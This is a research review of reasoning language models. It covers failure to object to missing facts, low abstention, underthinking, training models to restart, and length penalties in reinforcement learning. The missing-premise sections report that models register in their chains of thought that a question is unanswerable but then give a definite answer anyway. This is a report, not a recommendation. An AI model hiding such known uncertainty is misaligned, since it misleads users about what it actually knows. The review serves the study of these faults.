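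| Model | Type | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Objected that a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

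The ordinary models wrote a little less when a fact was missing, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Most of the reasoning models also objected less often. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, so reasoning at length doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to object. On the MATH set, where spotting the gap takes some mathematics, o1 objected 30.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o.

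One of the altered GSM8K questions says that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asks for its original price. If the discount was a fraction $d$, the original price was

$$\frac{19.50}{1-d}$$

A 20% discount gives $24.38 and a 50% discount gives $39, so the question has no single answer. GPT-4o explained this briefly and asked for the discount.

DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing discount early on and wrote that the original price was therefore impossible to determine. It then raised the possibilities that the question belonged to a larger set, that it was a trick, and that the price included sales tax. After dozens of paragraphs, it assumed a 25% discount and answered $26. The unaltered GSM8K question specifies a 25% discount, so R1 may have memorized that figure. If so, familiarity with a benchmark may explain some failures to object to altered versions of its questions.

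R1's early doubt was typical. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of thought paragraph by paragraph and mark the first one that questioned whether the problem gave enough information. On the GSM8K set, R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second of about 54 paragraphs. s1.1 did so in every response. The test was lenient, since a passing remark about an unstated condition could count, and GPT-4o's judgements were unstable enough that the researchers repeated each one three times. Still, the models noticed missing information much more often than they objected to it, and the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say so.

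### Readiness to say "I don't know"

Questions can lack an answer for many other reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much medicine to give it. The benchmark measures how often a model abstains when it should, by admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

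Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models their developers started from, and the decline extended to mathematics and science. But both had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning itself.

Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence, because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved in the earlier stages and then declined after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

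They also varied the reasoning budget of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the budget, while abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. The results for o1's effort settings were mixed. As in the missing-premise experiments, the chains of thought often contained uncertainty that the final answers left out. A prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often.

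In a follow-up, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with people, using questions from AbstentionBench and a set of word problems that each had one value removed. The models abstained less reliably than people did, even though the researchers warned them in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop if it was. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they needed only about the first quarter of it to identify the missing information. The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on both kinds of question.

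Newer models still have trouble abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on unanswerable questions about images and documents, and found that they almost never abstained under ordinary prompts. It did not isolate the effect of reasoning training. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), researchers disagree about whether reasoning training makes models invent more facts in general.

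### Why training would discourage objections

Automatic checking requires known answers, so the training sets usually contain only questions that have them. Training on these sets rewards a model for a guess that happens to be right, but never for objecting that a question can't be answered.

Such a training set may also teach a model to discount signs that a fact is missing and reread the problem instead. Every problem in the set is supposed to be solvable, so when a fact seems to be missing, the model has nearly always overlooked something, and rereading helps. When a fact really is missing, a model with that habit would plausibly reread the question again and again, as R1 did with Kyle's book. This would explain the long reasoning as well as the unjustified answer.

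Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how such training affects abstention. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable mathematics problems. Each problem was followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but refusing never earned a reward. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

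Fan and colleagues attribute the behaviour more to weak limits on length during reinforcement learning, but they showed that models can also learn it by imitation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions, and objected less often when a fact was missing.

### Training on unanswerable questions

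If the lack of unanswerable questions is the cause, adding some should help. Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite training problems so that they no longer had an answer, and replaced 10% of the training set with the results. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares training without and with the replacements:

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
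|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

This strongly supports the proposed cause of the missing refusals, at least in the three larger models. Accuracy fell mainly on harder problems. All four models did worse on the AMC test, though it has only 40 questions. Accuracy fell further with larger shares of unanswerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Some of the harm may come from faulty training questions. A manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's rewrites were unsuitable, and if a rewrite still has an answer, training penalizes the model for finding it.

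Refusals also rose to as much as 99% on unanswerable factual questions, although the training covered only mathematics. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well on these tests.

Another approach gives partial credit for abstaining on any question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $c$. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is greater than $c$. But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that training on this reward can collapse. With $c$ at 0.4, a small maze-solving model trained with GRPO soon abstained every time. Once every rollout is an abstention, every advantage is zero, so nothing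 pushes the model back towards solving problems.

Their remedy changes the quantity that training maximizes. If $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error, it becomes

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On AIME, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. Since the original success rate can't have been above 20.9%, the model lost at least one in seven of its correct answers. AIME problems have answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to recognize when a problem is too hard for it, which is a different skill from spotting a missing fact.

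Learning to abstain doesn't necessarily shorten the reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO with several rewards to train four small models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. A reward for accuracy alone, which counted a correct abstention as accurate, improved abstention but shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions only slightly, from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens.

Another of their rewards also penalized text written after the model had identified the gap. If a chain of thought has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

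$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625, while one that stops after 12 earns about 0.92. In principle, a model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found no sign of this. Reasoning on unanswerable questions fell to 591 tokens, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. A plain length penalty brought the reasoning down to 243 tokens but cost about nine points.

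### The case for a charitable reading

It sometimes makes sense to look for another way to read a puzzling question, because people often leave out things they expect the listener to supply. When participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study answered a supposedly unanswerable question, they had often made a specific assumption or chosen one reading of an ambiguous phrase. Someone asked to name the prime minister, for example, might reasonably name their own country's.

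Researchers score such answers differently, so part of the reported failure rate depends on the scoring rule. R1's final response about Kyle's book described the 25% discount as a common assumption, but Fan and colleagues' method counts a definite answer like this as a failure to object. The scoring instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list making assumptions as a form of abstention, so the same response might pass there.

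A charitable reading is most useful when one interpretation is much more likely than the others and a mistake would do little harm. Guessing the weight of a dog that needs medicine could be dangerous, and asking the owner takes one sentence. *EARS* (2026) describes a training method, Abstain-R1, that rewards models for following an abstention with a clarification.

Looking for a sensible reading of the question can justify some extra reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the search goes on for so long. When asked for the sum of two undefined Greek letters, γ and Ξ, s1.1 wrote more than 67 paragraphs. It considered readings from particle physics and a programming language, and finally added the letters' values as ancient Greek numerals to get 63.

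## Switching between approaches on hard problems

Models can also keep switching approaches on hard problems that do have an answer. They try one for a few hundred tokens, drop it for another, and generate thousands of tokens without following any to its end. Researchers call this underthinking, though the word can also mean reasoning too little overall, as on the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench.

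### Switches in correct and wrong responses

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for abandoning promising approaches too early. They divided each response into "thoughts", each pursuing one approach. To do this, they read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such phrases in every response and judge whether the approach really changed there.

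On AIME 2024, wrong responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 had on average 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more switches between thoughts. Because switches increased more than tokens did, the models apparently used fewer tokens between switches in wrong responses.

As with response length, problem difficulty could explain part of this gap, because the models switched more often on harder MATH500 problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that underthinking was more common on harder MATH500 problems and in wrong answers.

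### Testing the abandoned approaches

A model may switch because it abandons workable approaches too early, or because it doesn't understand the problem and has no good approach. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues gave each thought to two models distilled from R1, along with the problem and its correct answer. They asked each model to complete the reasoning if the thought could lead to the answer, and to rate its confidence out of 2. They counted a thought as correct if at least one model gave it a 2.

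More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few. In one example, QwQ identified two equations as ellipses early on, and setting the two expressions equal would have been a valid next step. Instead, it switched to another approach, went through 25 thoughts in total, and ended with a guess.

The 70% figure is probably too high. When the researchers tested the judges on 90 final thoughts with known outcomes, the judges passed about 18% of the wrong ones. If those errors were independent, a response with six worthless thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed. The judges also knew the answer, which makes it easier to see where an approach could lead. And even if a judge could finish a thought, the original model might not have been able to.

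The team's underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

$$\text{underthinking}=\frac{n-c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $c$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores zero. A model's score is the average over all its wrong responses. In the ellipse example, the first thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of about 0.95. The calculation resembles Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency, but it is applied to wrong responses.

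More accurate models don't always have lower scores. On AIME 2024, R1's score was 37.0% and QwQ's was 65.0%, but on the hardest level of MATH500, R1's was 65.4% and QwQ's was 58.2%. R1's MATH500 score covers only the 7.5% of problems it got wrong. The judges' false positives raise all these scores, especially for responses with many thoughts.

### A penalty on switching words

A more direct test is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy improves. Before a model draws its next token, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. Wang and colleagues lowered the logits of switching words near the start of each thought:

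$$\hat{z}_v=z_v-\alpha \quad\text{for switching words in the first }\beta\text{ tokens of a thought}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 3 and $\beta$ to 600 after trying combinations on the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a word with a 10% probability drops to about 0.6%. After 600 tokens, the model can switch freely again.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, later tested the same penalty on other models. The two teams' results on AIME 2024 were as follows:

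| Model | Tested by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Wang and colleagues | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wang and colleagues | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Peng and colleagues | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 62.1% | 58.3% |
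| Qwen3-32B | Peng and colleagues | 67.1% | 67.5% |

QwQ, the model on which Wang and colleagues had tuned the penalty, gained the most. Its gains elsewhere were smaller, at 0.6 points on the hardest MATH500 problems and 1.5 on GPQA. R1 gained only one point even though its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, so most of its switches were evidently not preventing it from reaching the right answer. Simply prompting R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

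Some switches are necessary. Peng and colleagues also tested a method that makes it almost impossible for the model to write words such as "wait" anywhere in its response. On AIME 2024, this lowered accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.2 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### Responses that go wrong early

*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite fault. In its experiments, models often started badly and then failed to recover.

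Researchers took wrong responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model trained extensively with reinforcement learning. They cut each response after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of starting over. For most wrong responses, accuracy was already substantially lower when the model continued from the first 20%, and it fell further as the model was given more of the wrong response.

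The researchers don't report the same test on correct responses, which would show how often accuracy appears to drop by chance. Still, the test measures what the model can do from a given point, so it is better evidence than the opinion of a judge who knows the answer.

Both findings can be true of the same response. In the ellipse example, the first fifth of the response would cover about 1,500 tokens, while the promising first thought took 411. A model could start with a good approach, abandon it, and be pursuing worse ones by the time it had written a fifth of its response.

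### Training a model to start again

The *Re²* method teaches a model to give up on a failing attempt. For each question, the model writes eight full responses. The software cuts each response at a random point in its first 80%, and the model writes eight continuations from that point. A continuation can end with an answer or with the sentence "It's better to redo the question", which ends the attempt.

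A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A restart earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch:

$$P_c\cdot\frac{1-P_r^{\,R}}{1-P_r}$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_r$ are the shares of correct answers and restarts among continuations of the other seven beginnings, and $R$ is the maximum number of new attempts, set to five. If 40% of those continuations are correct and 30% are restarts, the reward for a restart is 0.57. Continuing is then better only if the current attempt has more than a 57% chance of success.

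Restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to more than 30%. The researchers compared the method with DAPO, using the same number of generated tokens in training:

| Starting model | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, *Re²* | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, *Re²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.0% | 17.7% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 11.9% | 17.1% | 10.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.0% | 18.6% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
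| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 18.2% | 28.5% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.4% | 47.2% | 26.5% | 29.6% |

These gains come partly from more computation at test time, because the *Re²* models could keep restarting until they gave an answer. The researchers also compared the methods with equal numbers of samples, counting abandoned attempts toward the total and taking the most common answer. In this comparison, *Re²* led consistently only above 64 samples. With few samples, it could do worse than DAPO because many of its samples contained no answer.

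### When to continue and when to restart

Restarting raises accuracy only if a model can tell failing attempts from successful ones. Suppose each fresh attempt succeeds half the time. A model that restarts at random is still right half the time, but one that discards half of its failing attempts and none of its successful ones is right two-thirds of the time.

Restarting helped most on problems that the model could solve but often didn't. On a group of questions that the DAPO-trained model solved 51.2% of the time, the *Re²* model succeeded 81.7% of the time. If its individual attempts were no better than DAPO's, it must have discarded roughly three-quarters of the failing ones. On questions that the original model never solved, restarting didn't help, and the *Re²* model almost always chose to restart.

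Persisting with an approach helps when it would work if the model finished it. Peng and colleagues designed their training method to encourage persistence only in those cases. They split responses into thoughts, using switching phrases and sudden rises in the model's uncertainty to find the boundaries, and forced the model to continue from each thought without switching. If it reached the correct answer, training made that continuation more likely and the original one, with its later switches, less likely. They left thoughts that led to a wrong answer out of the training data.

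Across four models, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points and responses became 19% to 35% shorter. Much of the reduction in length came from easier problems. Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K's grade-school problems shrank from 1,759 tokens to 637 with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that the training also removed ordinary overthinking.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the training made models less able to abandon a wrong approach. They collected first thoughts that pointed in a wrong direction and had the models continue from them. Qwen3-8B recovered 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% afterwards. It could still change course, but it failed to recover in about three-quarters of these cases, which is consistent with the *Re²* results. A model that can judge its own progress would do well to finish an approach that is working, and otherwise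 to restart without the failed attempt in its context.

### The Apple puzzle study

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models reasoned less once puzzles became hard enough. They used puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.

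The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, they began to write less, although most were well below their length limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt barely helped. On the largest puzzles, Claude often stuck with an early wrong solution, which is closer to the failures in *Re²* than to frequent switching between approaches. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

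Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection, that the study had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures, was plainly correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, there is no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team later removed those cases, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

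Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves would be too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. The models failed at around eight, which takes 255 moves, so the limit can't be the reason, and Lawsen suggested that they stopped before reaching it. Lawsen also found that several models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks, but that test had few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that doesn't require keeping track of the disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the answer became unmanageably long.

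*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together usually avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few valid solutions.

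Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if reasoning doesn't suddenly fail. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that small random errors of this kind fit the collapse on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels. Guo and colleagues, who think the error rate also rises as the solution proceeds, found that running programs raised accuracy on rearrangement puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%. Accumulated errors explain the loss of accuracy but not why models reason less. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles, models tend to skip the intermediate states and go straight to the list of moves, which may account for some of the drop in reasoning.

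Later models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small versions but dropped abruptly beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Such failures are weak evidence about the limits of reasoning in general. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions to research problems in mathematics.

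### Wandering and the causes of length

Failed responses are hard to explain if responses grow longer only because models become more capable. Exploring different approaches is a useful skill that training should strengthen, but a model that drops one approach after another uses tokens without getting closer to an answer. Its response is long more because it hasn't found a solution than because it is good at finding one.

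The loss alone doesn't explain long wrong answers well either. Length normalization weakens the penalty on them, but that doesn't explain why they consist of abandoned approaches or why a chance to restart changes their length. Length normalization alone would also predict the opposite of the results in the *Re²* experiments. Wrong responses became noticeably longer than correct ones under DAPO, whose loss doesn't divide by each response's own length. Under *Re²*, whose published formula does, correct, wrong and restarted responses ended up about equally long.

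A simpler explanation is that when only a correct answer earns reward, a stuck model loses nothing by trying another approach, which occasionally works. Under *Re²*, the model can gain reward by stopping and restarting. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also generate responses differently, and a restart moves some of the switching into the next attempt.

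## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Reasoning models often write more than they need to reach a correct answer, and users pay for the extra tokens. Developers therefore try to train models to reason more briefly, usually by adding a length penalty that lowers the reward for longer responses. Shortening responses is easy, but keeping the model accurate on hard problems is more difficult and depends on details such as how the reward treats short wrong answers.

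### The cost of thinking tokens

Companies that sell access to reasoning models charge for the chain of thought even when they hide it from the user. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on.

The price per token can therefore be a poor guide to what a model costs to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks. At list price, a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $3.50 with Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 with GPT-5.2. Yet running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, because Gemini 3 Flash used about 209 million thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 used 34 million. On one AIME problem that both models solved in much the same way, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461.

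The model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of the comparisons between two models on the same tasks. When the researchers left out the cost of thinking tokens, the number of these reversals fell by 70%. In a revised version of the paper, which covers 12 sets of tasks, the share is 32%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in that version to both thinking tokens and the number of turns that models take on longer tasks. The totals don't account for how many answers were right, so the model that costs less to run is not necessarily better value.

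### Penalties near the length limit

The mildest kind of length penalty affects only responses that come close to the maximum length. If the maximum is $L_{\max}$ and the penalty starts $L_b$ tokens before it, a response of $\ell$ tokens in that final stretch loses

$$w\cdot\frac{\ell-(L_{\max}-L_b)}{L_b}$$

where $w$ is the largest possible loss. The text experiments in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* used a maximum of 32,768 tokens, a buffer of 4,096 and a weight of 0.3. The penalty therefore began at 28,672 tokens, and a response of 30,720 tokens, halfway through the buffer, lost 0.15. A correct answer earned 1, so accuracy still counted for much more.

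*DAPO* proposed this penalty, with a weight of 1 and a maximum of 20,480 tokens, mainly to make training more stable. A response that reaches the limit before its answer normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning is sound, and the researchers thought this could confuse the model. They first left such responses out of the update, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%.

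A penalty of this kind can't do much about overthinking on easy problems. The models trained with LUSPO averaged about 4,000 and 11,000 tokens on validation problems, so a typical response was far too short to reach the buffer.

### Rewarding a requested length

L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, trains a model to write as much as the prompt asks for. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the reward for its exact version as

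$$R-\lambda\,|\ell-\ell_T|$$

where $R$ is the reward for correctness, $\ell_T$ is the requested length and $\lambda$ sets the price of missing it. Suppose the request is for 1,000 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.0002. In the running example, the 800-token correct response scores 0.96 and the 200-token one scores 0.84, so the model learns to write more than 200 tokens. The method saves tokens only when someone asks for a short response, and someone has to know how much reasoning the problem needs.

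### Penalties relative to the group

GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so a penalty can compare their lengths with one another instead of with a fixed target. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such a penalty for its model Kimi k1.5. If $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, each response gets a length score of

$$S=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

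A correct response has this score added to its reward. A wrong response has it added only when it is negative, so a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. With a weight of 1, and with GRPO's formula for the advantages, the running example becomes:

| Outcome | Length in tokens | Length term | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.50 | 1.50 | +1.22 |
| Correct | 800 | +0.07 | 1.07 | +0.69 |
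| Wrong | 400 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.27 |

The model now learns to prefer the 200-token correct response to the 800-token one, and to avoid the long wrong response more strongly than the short one.

The length penalty causes a problem when every response in a group is wrong. A reward for correctness alone would provide no training signal from such a group. With the penalty, if all four responses in the example were wrong, the three shorter ones would get a reward of 0 and the longest would get −0.5. The advantages would be about +0.58 for each shorter response and −1.73 for the longest, so training would make the three shorter wrong answers more likely. On problems that the model can't yet solve, it would learn only to stop reasoning sooner.

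Two teams report trouble with this reward. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because training with it collapsed. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with it and found that it worked best among four length rewards when they limited test responses to 2,000 tokens, but that the model's accuracy suffered with a limit of 32,000. (Other teams wrote *Anti-Length Shift* and *When More is Less*.) The reward evidently didn't ruin Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot trained with a different algorithm.

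Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid the problem by penalizing only correct responses. The reward for a correct response is

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths. A wrong response always gets 0. Because the function $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is less than 1, even a very long correct response beats any wrong one. In the running example, $\mu$ is 500 and $s$ is 300. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the 200-token correct response earns 0.95 and the 800-token one earns 0.85.

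Arora and Zanette prove that this reward does not reduce accuracy in an idealized case where the model can learn to answer every question correctly. Real models can't, and for them the penalty can favour a less accurate method. Suppose a long approach to a problem succeeds 90% of the time and a short one 85% of the time, and correct responses earn 0.85 and 0.95 respectively, as above. The long approach earns about 0.77 on average and the short one about 0.81, so training favours the short one.

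The accuracy losses were small. Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, responses on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the method cut response length by about half and accuracy stayed similar.

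The strongest penalty tested, 0.4, shortened responses very quickly and lowered accuracy more than the weaker penalties did. Fine-tuning the models on their own shortest correct responses appeared to work worse than cutting off the original model's responses at a fixed length.

### When a small penalty acts like a large one

Arora and Zanette deliberately leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because this division can cancel the choice of $\alpha$. Suppose every response in a large group is correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response gets an advantage of

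$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. A penalty meant as a slight preference for brevity then has as much force as the reward for being right. When Arora and Zanette tested the division, response length and accuracy both fell sharply.

Li and colleagues point to dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths as another source of instability. A model's correct responses to an easy problem may all be about equally long. If two correct responses take 200 and 201 tokens, they earn the same rewards as responses of 200 and 800 tokens, because in both cases each response is one standard deviation from the mean. The pressure to save a single token on an easy problem can therefore be as strong as the pressure to save hundreds on a hard one.

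After 800 steps of training with Arora and Zanette's reward and $\alpha$ set to 0.2, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 60.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% after plain GRPO. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2*i* by 90 degrees, the model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward wrote one line of garbled working and gave the wrong answer.

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, accuracy was also only 76.0%, and responses were nearly as short, at 1,349 tokens compared with 1,265. A penalty 20 times smaller should have done much less harm if the only problem were the division by the standard deviation of the lengths. Li and colleagues describe GRPO's usual advantages as the basis of all their experiments, so their test probably included the division that Arora and Zanette had warned against. Training was also eight times as long as in the original experiments. The result shows that the reward is fragile,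 but it isn't a fair test of the method as its developers used it.

### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues propose an alternative called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat{R}=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the responses in the group. Multiplying keeps a wrong response's reward at zero, however short it is. In the running example, the average length is 750 tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the value used for mathematics, the 200-token correct response gets a reward of 0.92, the 800-token one gets 0.74, and both wrong ones get 0.

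To explain why adding a length score is riskier, Li and colleagues write out the advantage when the reward is $R+\lambda S$:

$$\hat{A}=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\operatorname{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

$\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group's averages. When all responses are equally right or equally wrong, the first term is zero and only length matters. In the experiments, adding a length score led to short, poor responses for every value of $\lambda$ tested.

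The GR³ paper acknowledges that when rewards are only 0 or 1, its multiplicative reward is equivalent to a penalty that applies only to correct responses. On mathematics problems, then, GR³ differs from Arora and Zanette's reward mainly in comparing each length with the average instead of dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths.

They also set $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a correct response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This can't work when every response in a group is correct. For example, if two correct responses take 500 and 1,500 tokens, their rewards average 0.764, but a correct response of 1,000 tokens would earn only 0.752, so its advantage would be negative. The researchers therefore leave such groups out of training. Dynamic outlier truncation, by contrast, acts only on those groups and also shortens responses.

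The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in accuracy and average tokens, were as follows:

| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 | 57.1%, 11,079 | 60.1%, 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 46.9%, 8,582 |
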